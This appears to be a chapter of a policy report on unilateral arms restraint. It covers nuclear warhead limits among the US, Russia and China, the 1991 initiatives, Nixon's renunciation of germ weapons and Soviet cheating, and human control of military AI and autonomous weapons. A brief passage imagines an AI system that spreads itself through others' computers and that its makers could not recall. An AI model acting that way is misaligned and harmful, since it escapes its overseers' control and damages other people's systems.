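The United States now won't limit its arsenal with Russia unless China joins, and China won't join until the United States and Russia have cut theirs, so each precondition blocks the other. The American refusal is harder to defend as prudence, at least for a short extension, because China could not have negated an American force of 1,550 deployed warheads in a year. An American official could fairly answer that nobody would have checked Russia's compliance while inspections were suspended, but letting the limits lapse did not restore inspections.

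Trump raised three-way talks at a meeting with President Xi Jinping in September, but the Chinese account of the meeting did not mention them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump, Xi, Putin Failing to Tackle the Nuclear Threat* (2026). China prefers an agreement among the five nuclear powers never to use nuclear weapons first. On 19 November the three presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Xi also proposed regular high-level exchanges and a way to communicate in a crisis, Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. By December there were still no negotiations on numbers of weapons.

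### Three ways to limit unequal arsenals

If the three governments did negotiate, they could set one ceiling for all, fix a ratio so that each keeps a set share, or have the United States and Russia come down to China's level while China stays where it is. The table applies each method to SIPRI's estimates of usable warheads. It sets the equal ceiling at 1,000, roughly the number the Pentagon expects China to have in 2030.

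| Method | United States (3,700 now) | Russia (4,400 now) | China (620 now) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ceiling of 1,000 | Cuts 2,700 (73%) | Cuts 3,400 (77%) | May add 380 (61%) |
| Present ratio, all cut by half | Cuts 1,850 | Cuts 2,200 | Cuts 310 |
| Larger powers cut to China's level | Cuts 3,080 (83%) | Cuts 3,780 (86%) | Stops growing |

The effect of an equal ceiling depends almost entirely on its level. A ceiling of 4,400 warheads would require no cuts and would let China multiply its arsenal by seven. At 1,000, the larger powers would give up about three quarters of their warheads, while China could carry out the expansion the Pentagon already expects.

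What the ceiling counts also matters. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that the United States, Russia and China could all voluntarily observe New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which China would be unlikely to exceed even if it loaded every launcher it has. China could then accept an equal limit without waiting for the other two to cut first. But a missile can carry several warheads, so countries with equal numbers of launchers can have very different numbers of warheads, and the Council warns that the arrangement could become unstable without formal verification.

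A fixed ratio is hardest on the smallest arsenal, even though every country cuts by the same percentage. If a surprise attack destroyed 90% of a country's warheads, China would have 62 left today, and 31 if every country had first cut by half. The United States would go from 370 surviving warheads to 185, which is still plenty. A freeze at present numbers, which the Arms Control Association recommends as a first step, also fixes the ratio. The United States would give up little more than the option of expanding, but China would have to abandon a build-up that is under way.

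If the United States and Russia reduced their arsenals to China's level, they would make the largest cuts. China would have to stop building too, or the target would keep rising. The American objection is that equal arsenals would leave the United States outnumbered by its two nuclear rivals combined. If each country had 620 warheads, Russia and China would together have 1,240. They might never fight on the same side, but an American president would be reckless to rely on that.

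A staged combination would address more of the complaints than any of these methods alone. For example, the United States and Russia could cut to 2,000 warheads each while China held at 620, and any side could stop if another broke the arrangement. China would get the large cuts it demands, and the United States would get an end to the growth of China's arsenal. The parties would still have to agree on what happens below 2,000, but they could do so after seeing whether the others had kept their word.

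A permanent ratio has a poor precedent in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set battleship tonnage for the United States, Britain and Japan at a ratio of 5:5:3. Japanese planners had wanted a fleet 70% the size of America's, because they estimated that an attacker crossing the Pacific needed a fleet one and a half times the size of the defender's. The American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's at 70%, but 1.67 times at 60%. Japan's government accepted 60%, partly because Britain and the United States agreed not to build new fortifications across much of the western Pacific.

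Many Japanese officers nevertheless saw the smaller share as an official ranking of their country below the Western powers. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would end the treaty, then demanded a common ceiling, and left the next naval conference in 1936 when it didn't get one. The ratio did not cause Japan's wars of expansion, but it gave opponents of cooperation a lasting grievance. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed this treaty and several later ones and found that none specified conditions under which it would end altogether. They mostly allowed dissatisfied states to leave. A follower that accepts a smaller share has good reason to ask for a date or condition on which that share will change.

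### The 1991 initiatives

The best example of a nuclear power making cuts first came at the end of the Cold War. In July 1991, after nine years of negotiations, President George H. W. Bush and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed START, a treaty cutting long-range nuclear weapons. In August, Soviet hard-liners tried to overthrow Gorbachev. The coup failed, but the Soviet Union was breaking up with thousands of short-range nuclear weapons spread among its republics, and there was no time to negotiate another treaty for that long.

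On 27 September Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads for its short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for use on or near a battlefield, from its surface ships and attack submarines, destroying many and storing the rest. He ordered long-range bombers off alert, along with 450 missiles that START would have retired anyway, and canceled several new weapons. He asked Gorbachev to take similar steps but did not wait for an answer.

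Gorbachev replied on 5 October, promising to destroy Soviet nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and warheads for tactical missiles, to remove tactical weapons from ships and submarines, and to withdraw air-defense warheads from their units. He also took bombers and 503 long-range missiles off alert and stopped nuclear tests for a year. He went further than Bush in some respects, proposing that both countries destroy all their naval tactical weapons, which the United States declined to do. The following January, Boris Yeltsin, president of newly independent Russia, confirmed these promises and made others, including one to destroy half the warheads for air-defense missiles.

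Much of this happened quickly. By the middle of 1992, the United States had withdrawn its ground-launched tactical weapons from abroad and its naval ones from the fleet, and Russia had brought back the tactical weapons in the other former Soviet republics. The United States did not dismantle its last nuclear artillery shell until 2003.

Nobody could check how many warheads Russia destroyed, because the initiatives were political promises with no inspections or exchange of figures. Outside estimates of the Soviet tactical stockpile in 1991 ranged from about 12,000 to nearly 22,000 warheads, so when Russia later said it had cut the stockpile by three quarters, outsiders could not tell how many warheads that meant. Kristensen and Korda estimate that Russia now has 1,794 tactical warheads, including 232 for its army, while the United States has 200. If they are right, Russia either kept or rebuilt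 army tactical warheads, which Gorbachev had promised to eliminate. The American promises have also weakened over time. The United States is developing a new nuclear cruise missile for the navy, much like those Bush moved from sea to storage ashore, and no treaty prohibits it.

### Osgood's graduated steps

Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, had described such a strategy three decades earlier in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a series of small conciliatory steps and explains that it wants to reduce tension. It invites the rival to respond without demanding a promise beforehand, carries out each step on schedule, and continues for a while even if the rival does nothing. The next steps can be larger if the rival reciprocates. If the rival takes advantage, the first side resists that encroachment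 and can then resume conciliation.

Osgood wanted the steps to be clear enough for the rival to verify, and he insisted that none should damage the ability to retaliate. With these limits, he answers Hobbes's objection to performing first. The first mover has no assurance that the rival will follow, but it isn't left defenseless, because it can survive losing whatever it risks on any one step.

In 1991, Bush publicly announced his measures and asked the Soviet Union to respond. He acted without a prior Soviet commitment and kept a powerful deterrent. Gorbachev answered eight days later, and both sides announced further measures in January 1992.

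In other ways, the 1991 initiatives fit Osgood's proposal poorly. Osgood wanted to begin with small steps and build trust between hostile powers, whereas Bush began with a huge package when the Cold War was nearly over. Bush's main worry was that Soviet weapons would fall into the wrong hands, and the weapons he gave up had lost much of their use, such as short-range missiles in West Germany that had been aimed at countries that were no longer enemies. Osgood also wanted moves to be verifiable, but the warheads were not counted. And because Gorbachev replied so soon, we can't learn from 1991 how long a leader should persist with a rival that doesn't respond, which is the hardest part of Osgood's advice to follow. The initiatives are good evidence that a first move can bring a quick response when both sides already want to end a competition, but much weaker evidence that it can make them want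 to end it.

### What made it safe to go first

Bush could take the risk because the United States still had more than ten thousand warheads after the withdrawals, many of them on submarines that the Soviet Union could not reliably find. If Gorbachev had ignored him, the United States would have lost some weapons it hardly needed, but it would have been just as able to answer a nuclear attack.

Many of the steps were also visible or easy to reverse. Host governments knew when American weapons had left their territory. A bomber could go back on alert, and a stored naval warhead could return to a ship. Destroying artillery shells was harder to reverse, but they were among the weapons the United States could most easily do without.

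Hidden warheads mattered little for the same reason. In the past year SIPRI raised its estimate of Russia's usable stockpile by 91, largely because it reassessed Russia's tactical weapons. That is about 2% of Russia's arsenal, and an error of that size wouldn't change whether the United States could retaliate. But 91 warheads would equal 15% of China's arsenal. If Russia and the United States had only 100 warheads each, 91 hidden ones would nearly double one side's force.

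The case for the largest arsenals cutting first is strongest at the beginning. The United States and Russia could give up many warheads before China's 620, or possible Russian cheating, threatened America's ability to retaliate, so China's demand that they go first is reasonable for the early cuts. As they approached China's level, they would need China to stop building and inspectors to look inside storage sites, which New START never required. The American demand that China take part is therefore reasonable for the later cuts.

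A leader in AI could borrow Osgood's method by announcing a short pause, carrying it out and extending it only if rivals responded. Keeping a reserve like Bush's would be harder, because an AI lead can shrink with every month of a pause, whereas a missile on a hidden submarine still deters after a rival has built more missiles.

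## Biological weapons: one power renounces without waiting

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, without requiring other countries to do the same. In his *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), he limited American work to defense and asked the Defense Department how to dispose of existing stocks. He also endorsed a British draft treaty banning the weapons, which only Canada had supported until then, and said he hoped other nations would follow. The Soviet Union later signed the treaty but secretly expanded its biological weapons program, whereas in 1991 it answered President Bush's unilateral nuclear cuts with cuts of its own.

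### Why Nixon did not wait

Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons were close to useless for a nuclear power. An October 1969 summary by the National Security Council staff describes them as unreliable and hard to control. A country under germ attack would need time to notice it, and its own germs would then need time to infect the enemy, so retaliation in kind would come too late to help. In an all-out nuclear war, the weapons would probably add nothing. The staff concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility".

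The weapons were also cheap, and the staff thought that virtually any industrial country could make them. The United States had thousands of nuclear weapons and little to gain if many weaker countries could threaten its cities with disease. Keeping the American stock also cost money, because the government had to keep replacing germs that decayed. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, favored keeping only defensive research.

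Domestic politics also favored renunciation. Wampler (2001), in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, recounts that the Vietnam War had fueled public criticism of the program. The biologist Matthew Meselson gave his former Harvard colleague Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, studies showing that the weapons were risky and of little use. The day after announcing the renunciation, Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that President Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved it.

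On the same day, Nixon made only a conditional commitment on chemical weapons, which he thought he might need. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) commits the United States never to use lethal or incapacitating chemical weapons first, but keeps a stock to deter other countries and to retaliate. Supporters of the stock had argued that an enemy who expected gas in return would also have to fight in masks and protective clothing. Biological weapons acted too slowly to have that effect, so Nixon did not need them and gave them up unconditionally.

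Nixon's two decisions suggest a test for any party asked to give up a capability first. The test is how much worse off that party would be without the capability if its rival cheated and nobody noticed. Nixon's advisers thought the United States would be hardly any worse off without germ weapons in that case, so he could act without knowing what Moscow would do.

### A treaty without inspections

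*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities. The Soviet Union had at first opposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, because earlier negotiations had always combined them with chemical ones, but it changed its position in 1971. The two governments then agreed on the text. They kept the British draft's ban on developing, making and stockpiling the weapons, but dropped a ban on research and the provisions for on-site verification. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

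In 1974 Fred Iklé, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, urged the Senate to ratify the biological weapons treaty even though nobody could properly verify compliance. In his testimony, *Statement by the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*, he conceded that verification was difficult in relatively closed societies, especially for the ban on development. But he argued that the treaty did not deny the United States a "militarily viable option", and that "verifiability is therefore less important." He also said that the weapons were morally repugnant, and that wide membership could discourage secretive competition in a science that would otherwise stay open. The United States had already disarmed, so by ratifying it would gain other countries' legal promises while giving up almost nothing more.

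This reasoning is sound, but it depends on the military judgment of 1969. Iklé recognized this and warned the senators not to treat the convention's limited verifiability as a precedent for agreements where "these special conditions" did not hold.

### What Moscow did

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928. At the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the convention, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved what Leitenberg calls a massive expansion. The enlarged program had 40 to 50 facilities, some of them in the agriculture and health ministries or in Biopreparat, an organization that posed as civilian. Several plants were ready to begin mass production within a year of being ordered to.

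Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, tries to explain why the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons program just as the United States ended its own. The Soviet documents from that time are still secret, so he relies largely on interviews with scientists from the program, and much of his account is informed inference. He gives a central role to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Soviet leadership and feared that his country was falling hopelessly behind in biology. Ovchinnikov seems to have decided that the leaders would fund an effort to catch up only if he promised them weapons. His ally, General Yefim Smirnov, ran the existing program and had to defend it against officers who saw no need for biological weapons when the Soviet nuclear arsenal was growing. Both men could argue that the Americans were bound to use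 the new techniques of genetic engineering to make weapons.

Nixon's renunciation should have weakened that argument, but many Soviet officials did not believe him, or said they did not. The KGB told Soviet bioweapons scientists that American weapons work was continuing. One theory was that the Americans had moved it to universities and private companies. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation toured the former American weapons buildings, which were about to become cancer laboratories, and its leader complained that the visit was superficial.

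The United States gave such suspicions some support. The CIA kept a small stock of germs and toxins in breach of Nixon's order, as a Senate committee revealed in 1975. American agencies had also been feeding Moscow false information about their weapons research, and for more than a year after Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to suggest that a secret offensive program was continuing. But the CIA's stock became public years after Moscow had decided to expand its program, and Leitenberg concludes from his interviews that the double agent's messages did not affect the decision. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officials must have known that the Americans had really stopped. The ambitions of Soviet scientists and generals therefore explain the expansion better than an honest mistake does.

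Western governments learned how large the program was when the director of one Soviet institute defected to Britain in 1989. American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991 to close it. Leitenberg says Gorbachev knew about the program but repeatedly denied that it existed. Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 under American pressure. CISSM (2019), a security studies center at the University of Maryland, describes his admission as the only time a superpower has admitted totally violating an arms control treaty made since 1945.

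Yeltsin promised to end the program, and in September 1992 Russia agreed to let American and British visitors into its military laboratories. Russian negotiators then stalled until the talks ended in 1996. Foreign aid programs opened the sites run by Biopreparat and the agriculture ministry, and outsiders could confirm that those sites had moved to legitimate work. But the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014, and he says it remains unknown when, or whether, the program fully ended.

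### The inspection protocol of 2001

From the mid-1980s, governments tried to add inspections, which the convention lacked. Their approach, described by Dando and Whitby (2025), resembled that of the 1993 chemical weapons treaty. Countries would declare their relevant sites, and inspectors would visit some routinely and others when a member raised a suspicion.

In July 2001 President George W. Bush's administration rejected the draft. Edward Lacey, a State Department official, told Congress that the draft could not show whether a country was complying, since the convention was "inherently difficult to verify", according to International Information Programs' *U.S. Official Testifies on Biological Weapons Convention Protocol* (2001). The administration also said that inspections would endanger national security and confidential business information. Wampler notes that some of the secrets it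 wanted to protect concerned biological research it regarded as defensive.

Susan Koch, a Pentagon official, had earlier defended the protocol before Congress. According to International Information Programs, she accepted that small amounts of a biological weapon can matter militarily and that a country can make them quickly. She didn't expect the protocol to "solve" the problem, but thought more openness would strengthen confidence in the treaty.

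Koch's more modest standard seems right. Inspectors might well miss a single laboratory, but the Soviet program had dozens of sites and would have been much harder to pass off as civilian if foreigners could have visited them. The Russian sites that opened in the 1990s show that visits can settle doubts when the host cooperates. Lacey's objection is stronger when the host does not, as the closed military laboratories show. Even so, the country that had renounced the weapons without waiting for others was now refusing checks that might have shown it had kept its word.

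### What did cheating cost, and what would waiting have gained?

Defenders of Nixon's decision say the United States gave up little and in return helped create a treaty and a shared expectation that decent governments do not have biological weapons. Critics answer that the United States trusted a promise it could not check, and that the Soviet Union exploited this trust for nearly two decades.

The critics are right about the deception, but it did the United States much less harm than one might expect. Leitenberg reports that the Soviet delivery systems could not reach the continental United States, except for Alaska. They threatened Europe, NATO forces there and China. In a war they could have been catastrophic for America's allies, who bore more of the risk of American restraint than Americans did, but no such war came. An American germ arsenal would also have given the allies little protection.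 The National Security Council's staff had already judged that such weapons were of doubtful value for deterrence, and the United States could still threaten nuclear retaliation. The Soviet program did kill people in the Soviet Union, when anthrax escaped at Sverdlovsk in 1979.

Moscow would probably not have accepted inspections in exchange for the American stock, and that trade would have been the best reason for waiting. Even in the mid-1990s, when Russia was much weaker, had admitted the violation and had agreed in writing to open its military laboratories, it still kept foreigners out. The stock was also a poor bargaining chip because the Americans thought it had almost no military value. If they had kept their offensive program, Smirnov could have pointed to a real American threat.

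Waiting might have protected the United States against technological surprise. The advisers of 1969 judged the germ weapons they knew, and within a few years scientists learned to transfer genes between organisms. Nixon's order partly addressed this risk by allowing research into offensive uses where defense required it. The exception was prudent, but it made American restraint harder to prove, because an outsider would have trouble telling such research from weapons development.

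The norm is harder to assess. By 1974, 110 countries had signed the convention, but CISSM reports that half a dozen or more had decided to develop biological weapons by the end of the 1980s. Perhaps many others would have done so without the treaty, but there is no way to test this. The treaty did give the American and British governments a legal promise to cite when they confronted Gorbachev, although he continued to deny the program.

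Much of the disagreement concerns two different decisions, Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 and the signing of the treaty in 1972. The renunciation would have been right even if Nixon had expected the Soviet Union to cheat, because his reasons did not depend on Soviet honesty. The treaty did depend on it, but signing was still reasonable because refusing would not have stopped the Soviet program. Treating the Soviet signature as proof of disarmament, however, would have been reckless.

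### A closer comparison for AI than warheads

A state that destroys its biological weapons still has scientists who know how to make more. Leitenberg found that in 1986 Soviet leaders discussed a plan to destroy their stockpile but keep the rest of the program. Even if they had faithfully carried out the plan, they could have produced weapons on a large scale within a year. A company that deletes an AI model is in a similar position if it keeps the training methods, data and staff. It would have to pay for the training again but would already know how to do it.

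Much of the equipment also has peaceful uses. Biopreparat could pose as a drug manufacturer because real drug manufacturers also use laboratories and fermentation tanks. Data centers are ambiguous in the same way. AI companies asked to admit inspectors would probably object, as Washington did in 2001, that the inspectors might learn business secrets.

Secret work on biological weapons can also fit in a small site. AI is less similar in this respect, because training a frontier model takes a very large data center. But running or modifying a finished model takes far less equipment, so some forbidden work could fit in an ordinary building.

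Nixon's decision still does not show that a country leading in AI could stop first as safely. Germ weapons earned no money, and the convention allowed civilian biology, so the United States could give up the weapons and still build a biotechnology industry. A country that stopped developing frontier AI would lose commercial products and scientific tools along with whatever it feared. Germ weapons also could not overcome a nuclear deterrent. Nobody knows whether very advanced AI could, for example by finding hidden submarines or disabling command systems. A leader that took that possibility seriously could not assume it would survive if a rival cheated.

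Iklé's warning about precedents therefore applies to frontier AI as a whole. But some narrower capabilities might pass the test that germ weapons passed. For instance, an AI system built to spread itself through other people's computers would have little commercial value, and its makers might be unable to control or recall it. A government that had other ways to deter an attack could give up such a system without waiting for its rivals, and would lose little if one of them secretly built it.

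## Military AI: nuclear launch decisions and autonomous weapons

A government can promise to keep computers from starting a nuclear war without waiting for its rivals, because it probably doesn't want its own computers to have that power. By the end of 2024, the United States, Britain, France and China had all said that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. Restraint is harder with autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets, because armies expect to win battles with them. UN talks on these weapons began in 2014, and in November 2026 governments still could not agree that any eventual rules should be binding.

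### Human control of nuclear launch

In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made nearly the same promise a few months earlier, in a joint paper for that year's NPT Review Conference. None of the three made the promise depend on what Russia or China did. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, said the United States would welcome a similar statement from both countries.

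Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024 and, according to the White House, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese account of the meeting included the same point. Russia did not take part.

The Lima statement covers less than the promises of 2022, in which the three Western governments also promised to keep people involved in actions that inform a decision, such as judging whether a warning of attack is real. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning center, correctly judged that a satellite alarm showing incoming American missiles was false. A government could replace Petrov with a computer and still keep to the Lima statement, as long as a person gave the final order. That person might have only a few minutes and no good way to tell whether the computer was wrong.

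Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is the only public source for what Trump and Xi agreed about military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by SI (superintelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI in general). He said they had also agreed that neither country should let it be "autonomous for major military actions". He did not mention nuclear launch, although it would presumably count as a major military action.

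Bessent's sentence sets two limits, one for any military decision and one only for major actions. Reuters, in the Straits Times article, led with the broad limit, while Bloomberg, in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, led with the narrow one. A drone attacking a truck would need a person involved under the broad limit but could act alone under the narrow one. "Involved" could mean approving each strike, or merely ordering an operation in which a machine picks the targets.

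VOA reports that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. Rediff (2026) quotes the Chinese news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control". That is a proposal by Xi, and it isn't specifically about weapons. If one military later fielded a system that seemed to break the understanding, the other would have no agreed text to cite.

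Nobody can check whether governments keep their written promises, either. None of the promises provides for inspections, and nuclear command systems are among the last things a government would show a rival. Outsiders can read published doctrine and talk to retired officers, but a government could change its practice without announcing it.

This matters less than it would for most promises. As with Nixon's decision on germ weapons, the question is how much worse off a party would be without a capability if its rival secretly kept it. If China secretly let a computer launch its missiles, the United States would be in more danger, but doing the same would not make it safer. Its submarines could still retaliate on a president's order, and a second computer would only add another way to start a war by mistake. Bessent also separated the promise from the AI race. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes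 him as saying that the United States "must stay ahead", but that keeping a human involved in major operations has "nothing to do with competition".

The promise is harder for some countries to make than for others. If a government fears that a surprise attack could kill its leaders before they gave any order, it has a reason to automate retaliation. The Soviet Union built Perimeter in the 1980s to deal with this danger, though it left the last step to officers in a bunker. China's small arsenal is more exposed to a first strike than America's, so China made the larger concession in the Lima statement. Xi may have agreed because even a government with that fear prefers to leave the decision to a person, or because he knew nobody could enforce the promise.

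### The Geneva talks

*A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross, defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. A drone is autonomous in this sense if its operator tells it to search an area and attack any tank it finds. If the operator picks out the tank, the drone isn't autonomous, even if it steers itself the rest of the way.

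Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict particular weapons, and one agreed in 1995 banned lasers designed to blind people. The parties decide by consensus, so any party can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (mandate reproduced in CCW, 2025). This allowed the experts to work on rules before the parties had decided whether the rules would be binding.

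The group met for thirty days over three years. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) gives its working definition, which covers any combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. In September 2026 the group adopted a report by consensus. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarized the report at a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said it includes the definition, affirms that the laws of war apply to these weapons, requires human judgment and control, and lists ways to reduce risks and hold people accountable.

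Austria's delegate complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reports that the United States and Russia removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. Less than three months later, Bessent said Trump had agreed to something close to this requirement with Xi. The Trump administration was apparently willing to state the principle on television but not to accept a specific version of it in a UN text.

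Support for negotiations had been growing. According to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2025, 2026), 42 states said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, and over 70 had said so by August 2026. In October, 163 states voted in the UN General Assembly for a resolution calling for negotiations. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and that China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among nine that abstained.

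The CCW's Review Conference, held every five years, opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day because it objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, join the debate. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. They wanted a treaty within a year. The United States proposed taking five years to write a non-binding instrument.

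After arguing through the last night, the parties agreed early on 21 November to give the expert group two more years. The group is to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity. The new mandate commits the parties to work on an instrument, which the old one did not, but every government can still veto both the rules and making them binding.

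### Who wants whom to be bound

Russia has not offered to limit itself if others do. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting that Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons had big advantages, and that each state should decide for itself how to keep them under human control. If Russia means this, American restraint would not lead it to restrain itself.

The United States also argues that existing law applies, but it has been more willing to compromise. A Pentagon directive revised in 2023 required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but banned no type of weapon. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”. Rusia a blocat la ONU tratatul* reports that diplomats told the Guardian the Russians deliberately obstructed the November talks while the Americans looked for a text everyone could accept. The American delegation pointed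 to an unwritten understanding with China, telling the conference that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control, but it still would not commit to a binding treaty.

China's position is the hardest to determine. In 2018 it said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing or making them, according to TIME's *Could China Develop Killer Robots in the Near Future?*. In a paper for the Geneva talks that year, it listed the features of such weapons, including that nobody could stop them once they had started. Few generals would want a weapon like that, so banning it would require China to give up very little. In September 2026 China's delegate said his government favored new rules for emerging military technologies. China then abstained in the General Assembly in October, and in November the Guardian counted it among the states that supported a new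 protocol or were open to one.

Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls this "carefully cultivated ambiguity". Peter Singer, an expert on modern warfare quoted by TIME, thought China was developing the technology while using international law to limit its competitors. TIME adds that quite a few countries might accuse the United States of the same thing. A ban that covered only use would suit a follower well, since it could keep catching up while the leader promised not to use what it had already built.

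India and Pakistan disagree about autonomous weapons in line with their military positions. In 2023, India voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject. At the 2026 preparatory meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026), it welcomed the experts' report but stressed that states face different security conditions. Pakistan, which has a much smaller defense budget, was the first government to call for a ban, in 2013, and proposed a binding instrument in 2023.

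Pakistan, as the weaker party, wants a limit that would stop India from pulling ahead with a new weapon, but refuses one that would lock in an existing gap. It has blocked talks on ending the production of bomb material, arguing that a halt would preserve India's larger stock.

More than a hundred states want binding rules on autonomous weapons. They don't ask the leading military powers to stop first, because a treaty would bind everyone at once. Most of these states have little prospect of matching those powers in such weapons, so they would give up little by joining, which weakens their bargaining position. But many have good reason to fear being targeted. Palestine's delegate complained that developers test the weapons mainly on people in the Global South, including Palestinians, and then sell them abroad as battle-tested.

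Weaker states with a powerful enemy don't all want the same thing. North Korea voted against the October resolution and boasted of a new AI-enabled torpedo system a few weeks later. Ukraine, which relies heavily on drones against a larger army, supported a new protocol or was open to one. Its drone operators increasingly assign a task to a group of machines instead of steering each one, РБК-Україна reports, but manufacturers expect people to keep deciding whether to strike. Ukraine could probably accept a rule requiring a person to make that decision, at least until Russian jamming made the rule too great a military disadvantage.

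Reports conflict on whether France and Germany wanted binding rules. The Guardian lists them among the countries that wanted a non-binding agreement, along with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, citing the American broadcaster NPR, lists them among at least 50 countries seeking a timetable for binding rules. In September, France's delegate had asked only for a mandate "to discuss a future instrument", which is consistent with either report.

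Under the consensus rule in Geneva, none of the CCW's 128 parties accepts new rules until all of them agree to proceed, so no government had to demand that others go first. This protects a state from restraining itself alone, as would a pledge that takes effect after enough signatures. But such a pledge can succeed without the most reluctant government, whereas under consensus Belarus could stop everyone else. Panama's delegate complained that some states were using consensus as a veto. The United States had argued earlier that the CCW was the best forum because it included all the key countries. Rules without those countries would leave out many of the most advanced weapons, but including them under consensus also gives the countries with the most to lose a say over whether any rules exist.

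### Why autonomy is harder to give up

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, which is short but leaves time for a person to decide. A drone may have only seconds to act. If the enemy jams its radio link, a drone can still attack if it chooses its own target, but not if it needs an operator's permission. A ship under attack by a hundred drones may not have enough people to approve every shot in time. An army that accepted a rule against autonomous weapons could therefore lose a battle to one that ignored it.

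Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that China's military wants to use AI to make decisions faster and act before its adversaries. The United States has similar ambitions. Frudd reports that on 30 September, seven weeks before the meeting in Shenzhen, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the US military's AI and drone capabilities.

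Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defense minister, said at a summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026 that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" over military AI. They want responsible limits but don't want to limit themselves more than their adversaries do. This description seems right for battlefield speed, because an army does better with autonomous weapons if its enemy has them, and better still if its enemy doesn't. But most governments would rather keep a person in charge of nuclear launches whatever the other side does, so they don't face this dilemma there and can promise restraint first.

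Inspections could help with a prisoner's dilemma by giving each army evidence that the other was keeping the rules, but they would be very hard to design for autonomous weapons. The same drone can wait for an operator's approval or attack on its own, depending on its software. TIME notes that once a robot can reliably recognize a face or an object, a few more lines of code would let it kill automatically. An army could load different software the day after an inspector examined its drones. Counting the drones would not help either, because a treaty that allowed human-controlled drones would permit the same hardware.

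Even the use of autonomous weapons in war is hard to establish. The ICRC describes them as "already a reality", whereas experts cited by IBTimes UK say there is no evidence yet that anyone has used fully autonomous lethal weapons. The disagreement is partly about definitions, but it would also be difficult to tell from a destroyed truck whether a person had approved the attack, and the army that holds the records has little reason to share them.

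### Promises that nobody can check

A promise can change what a military does even if other countries can't verify it. If a government declares that a person must approve each strike, its lawyers can write the rule into manuals, its instructors can teach it, and its procurement officers can order weapons with an approval step built in. Officers trained under the rule may object to dropping it. A legislature can also turn the promise into law. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human judgment and skills as the American military adopts AI, though Congress has not passed them.

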